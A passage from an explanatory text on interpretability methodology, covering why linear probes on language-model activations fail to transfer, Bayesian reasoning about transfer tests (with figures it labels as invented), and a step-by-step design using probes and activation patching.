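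A probe sometimes fails on new data only because the offset or scale has changed, while its direction is still right. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes that grade essays by language learners worked on new essays from the same collections but not on essays from a different one. There, the linear probe for Qwen3-4B often predicted grades outside the possible range, especially after layer 25. The paper suggests that the model stops representing proficiency linearly around that layer. But a general shift in the states, caused for example by a different essay topic, could also push every prediction up or down. To check this, a researcher could keep the probe's direction and refit only its offset and scale. If that restores the accuracy, the direction carried over.

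Training may also have given the probe the wrong direction even though a better one was available. This happened in the worked example with the XOR of two bits, and it also happened in a real experiment with truth probes. Linear discriminant analysis starts from the difference between the average states for true and false statements, then adjusts it for how the states vary in the training data. The adjustment made the probe more accurate on the dataset it was trained on, but *How well do truth probes generalise?* found that the adjusted probe transferred worse than the plain difference. The adjustment presumably suited features of that one dataset.

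The natural remedy is to train the probe on more varied data, because a direction that works for several formats is less likely to depend on the details of one. Varied data also helps show which of the two problems caused a failure. If one probe trained on the old and new formats together can read both, a common direction may exist that the original probe missed. But a joint probe can also combine two separate codes by adding their directions, provided each code is inactive in the other format. The researcher therefore needs to test the joint probe on a third format, where such a combination has no reason to work.

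Even probes that do well on their own data often fail in this way. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) tested probes that estimate a model's chance of answering a question correctly. The probes transferred reasonably well to other datasets in the same field, particularly within mathematics, but not consistently between fields, such as from factual questions to mathematics. These probes don't read intermediate results, but the findings suggest that an ordinary failure to transfer would be unsurprising.

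### How far one result should move a reader

Bayes' rule shows how to combine these possibilities. All the figures here are invented. Suppose a reader considers it equally likely that a model computes a certain intermediate result and that it doesn't. If the model computes it, the probe has a 0.6 probability of passing the transfer test, since it could still fail for the reasons above. If the model doesn't compute it, the probability is 0.15, because the new problems may preserve a shortcut. Then

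P(computed | pass) = (0.5 · 0.6) / (0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.15) = 0.80

P(computed | fail) = (0.5 · 0.4) / (0.5 · 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.85) = 0.32

A pass multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.15 = 4. A failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.85 ≈ 0.47, roughly halving them. A pass is therefore stronger evidence than a failure in this example, but that depends on the test. The next table, also with invented figures, keeps the even prior odds and varies the two probabilities.

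| Test | Pass if computed | Pass if not computed | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Light rewording | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Large size shift | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| The example above, with varied training data and only problems the model solves | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.11 |

A test with light rewording is easy to pass whether or not the model computes its answers internally, so success means little. Success is most convincing after a large size shift, but failure there is the least informative. As the last row shows, the precautions against misleading failures only slightly change how much a pass counts as evidence, but they make a failure count for much more.

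The probability after a pass also depends on the probability before it. In the first example, a reader who gave the computation a probability of 0.2 would give it 0.5 after a pass. A reader who started at 0.5 would reach 0.94 after two passes if the tests were independent. But tests on two rewordings that preserve the same shortcut are far from independent, so the second pass would add almost no evidence.

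"Computed" in this example means only that the model has worked out the value somehow. If a bag of heuristics is about as likely to pass the test as a proper algorithm, as may be true for addition, the ratio of those two probabilities is close to 1, and even a perfect score should hardly change a reader's view of whether the computation is deep or shallow.

### A design for the test

The steps below put the controls in a workable order. Several follow Merin's recommendations, including using minimal pairs and removing copies before patching. The example is again "b = 2 + 3, a = b + 1", with b as the intermediate result.

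1. List the ways the model could answer without computing b, and what a probe would read in each case. It might hold only copies of the 2 and the 3, for instance, or look up the answer from all three numbers.
2. Choose new problems on which these explanations predict different readings, and opposite ones if possible. Change the format and the size in separate tests, so that a failure points to one of them.
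3. Check the model's answers on the new problems. If it rarely solves them, choose easier ones before training any probe.
4. Train a linear probe for b on several wordings and lengths. Choose its layer and token position using only these old problems, and decide in advance what score will count as a pass. On the same data, train one comparison probe on the input digits alone and another for a function of them that the model doesn't need.
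5. Apply all three probes, unchanged, to the new problems. Report their scores next to the rate for guessing and the score of a probe trained directly on the new problems. Look at the errors too, because they can show what the probe relied on. If the second number was always 3 in training, for example, a probe that outputs 5 for "2 + 6" has probably learned to add 3 to the first number.
6. If the probe for b fails, refit its offset and scale, then train new probes at other layers and positions. If one of them works, train a joint probe and test it on a third format. If none does, use minimal pairs before concluding that b is absent.
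7. Patch the new problems, whether or not the original probe passed. Replace whole states first to find the positions that affect the answer. Then replace only the directions for b, after removing those of the copied digits. Choose pairs for which a model that uses b should give an answer that is wrong for both problems. Compare the result with random directions and with a value that the model certainly uses, at a similar distance from the answer and with a similar strength.
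8. On longer problems, patch the earliest intermediate result and apply the probes for the later ones. If the model works through a chain, their readings should change to the values that follow from the patched one, in order, and so should the answer.
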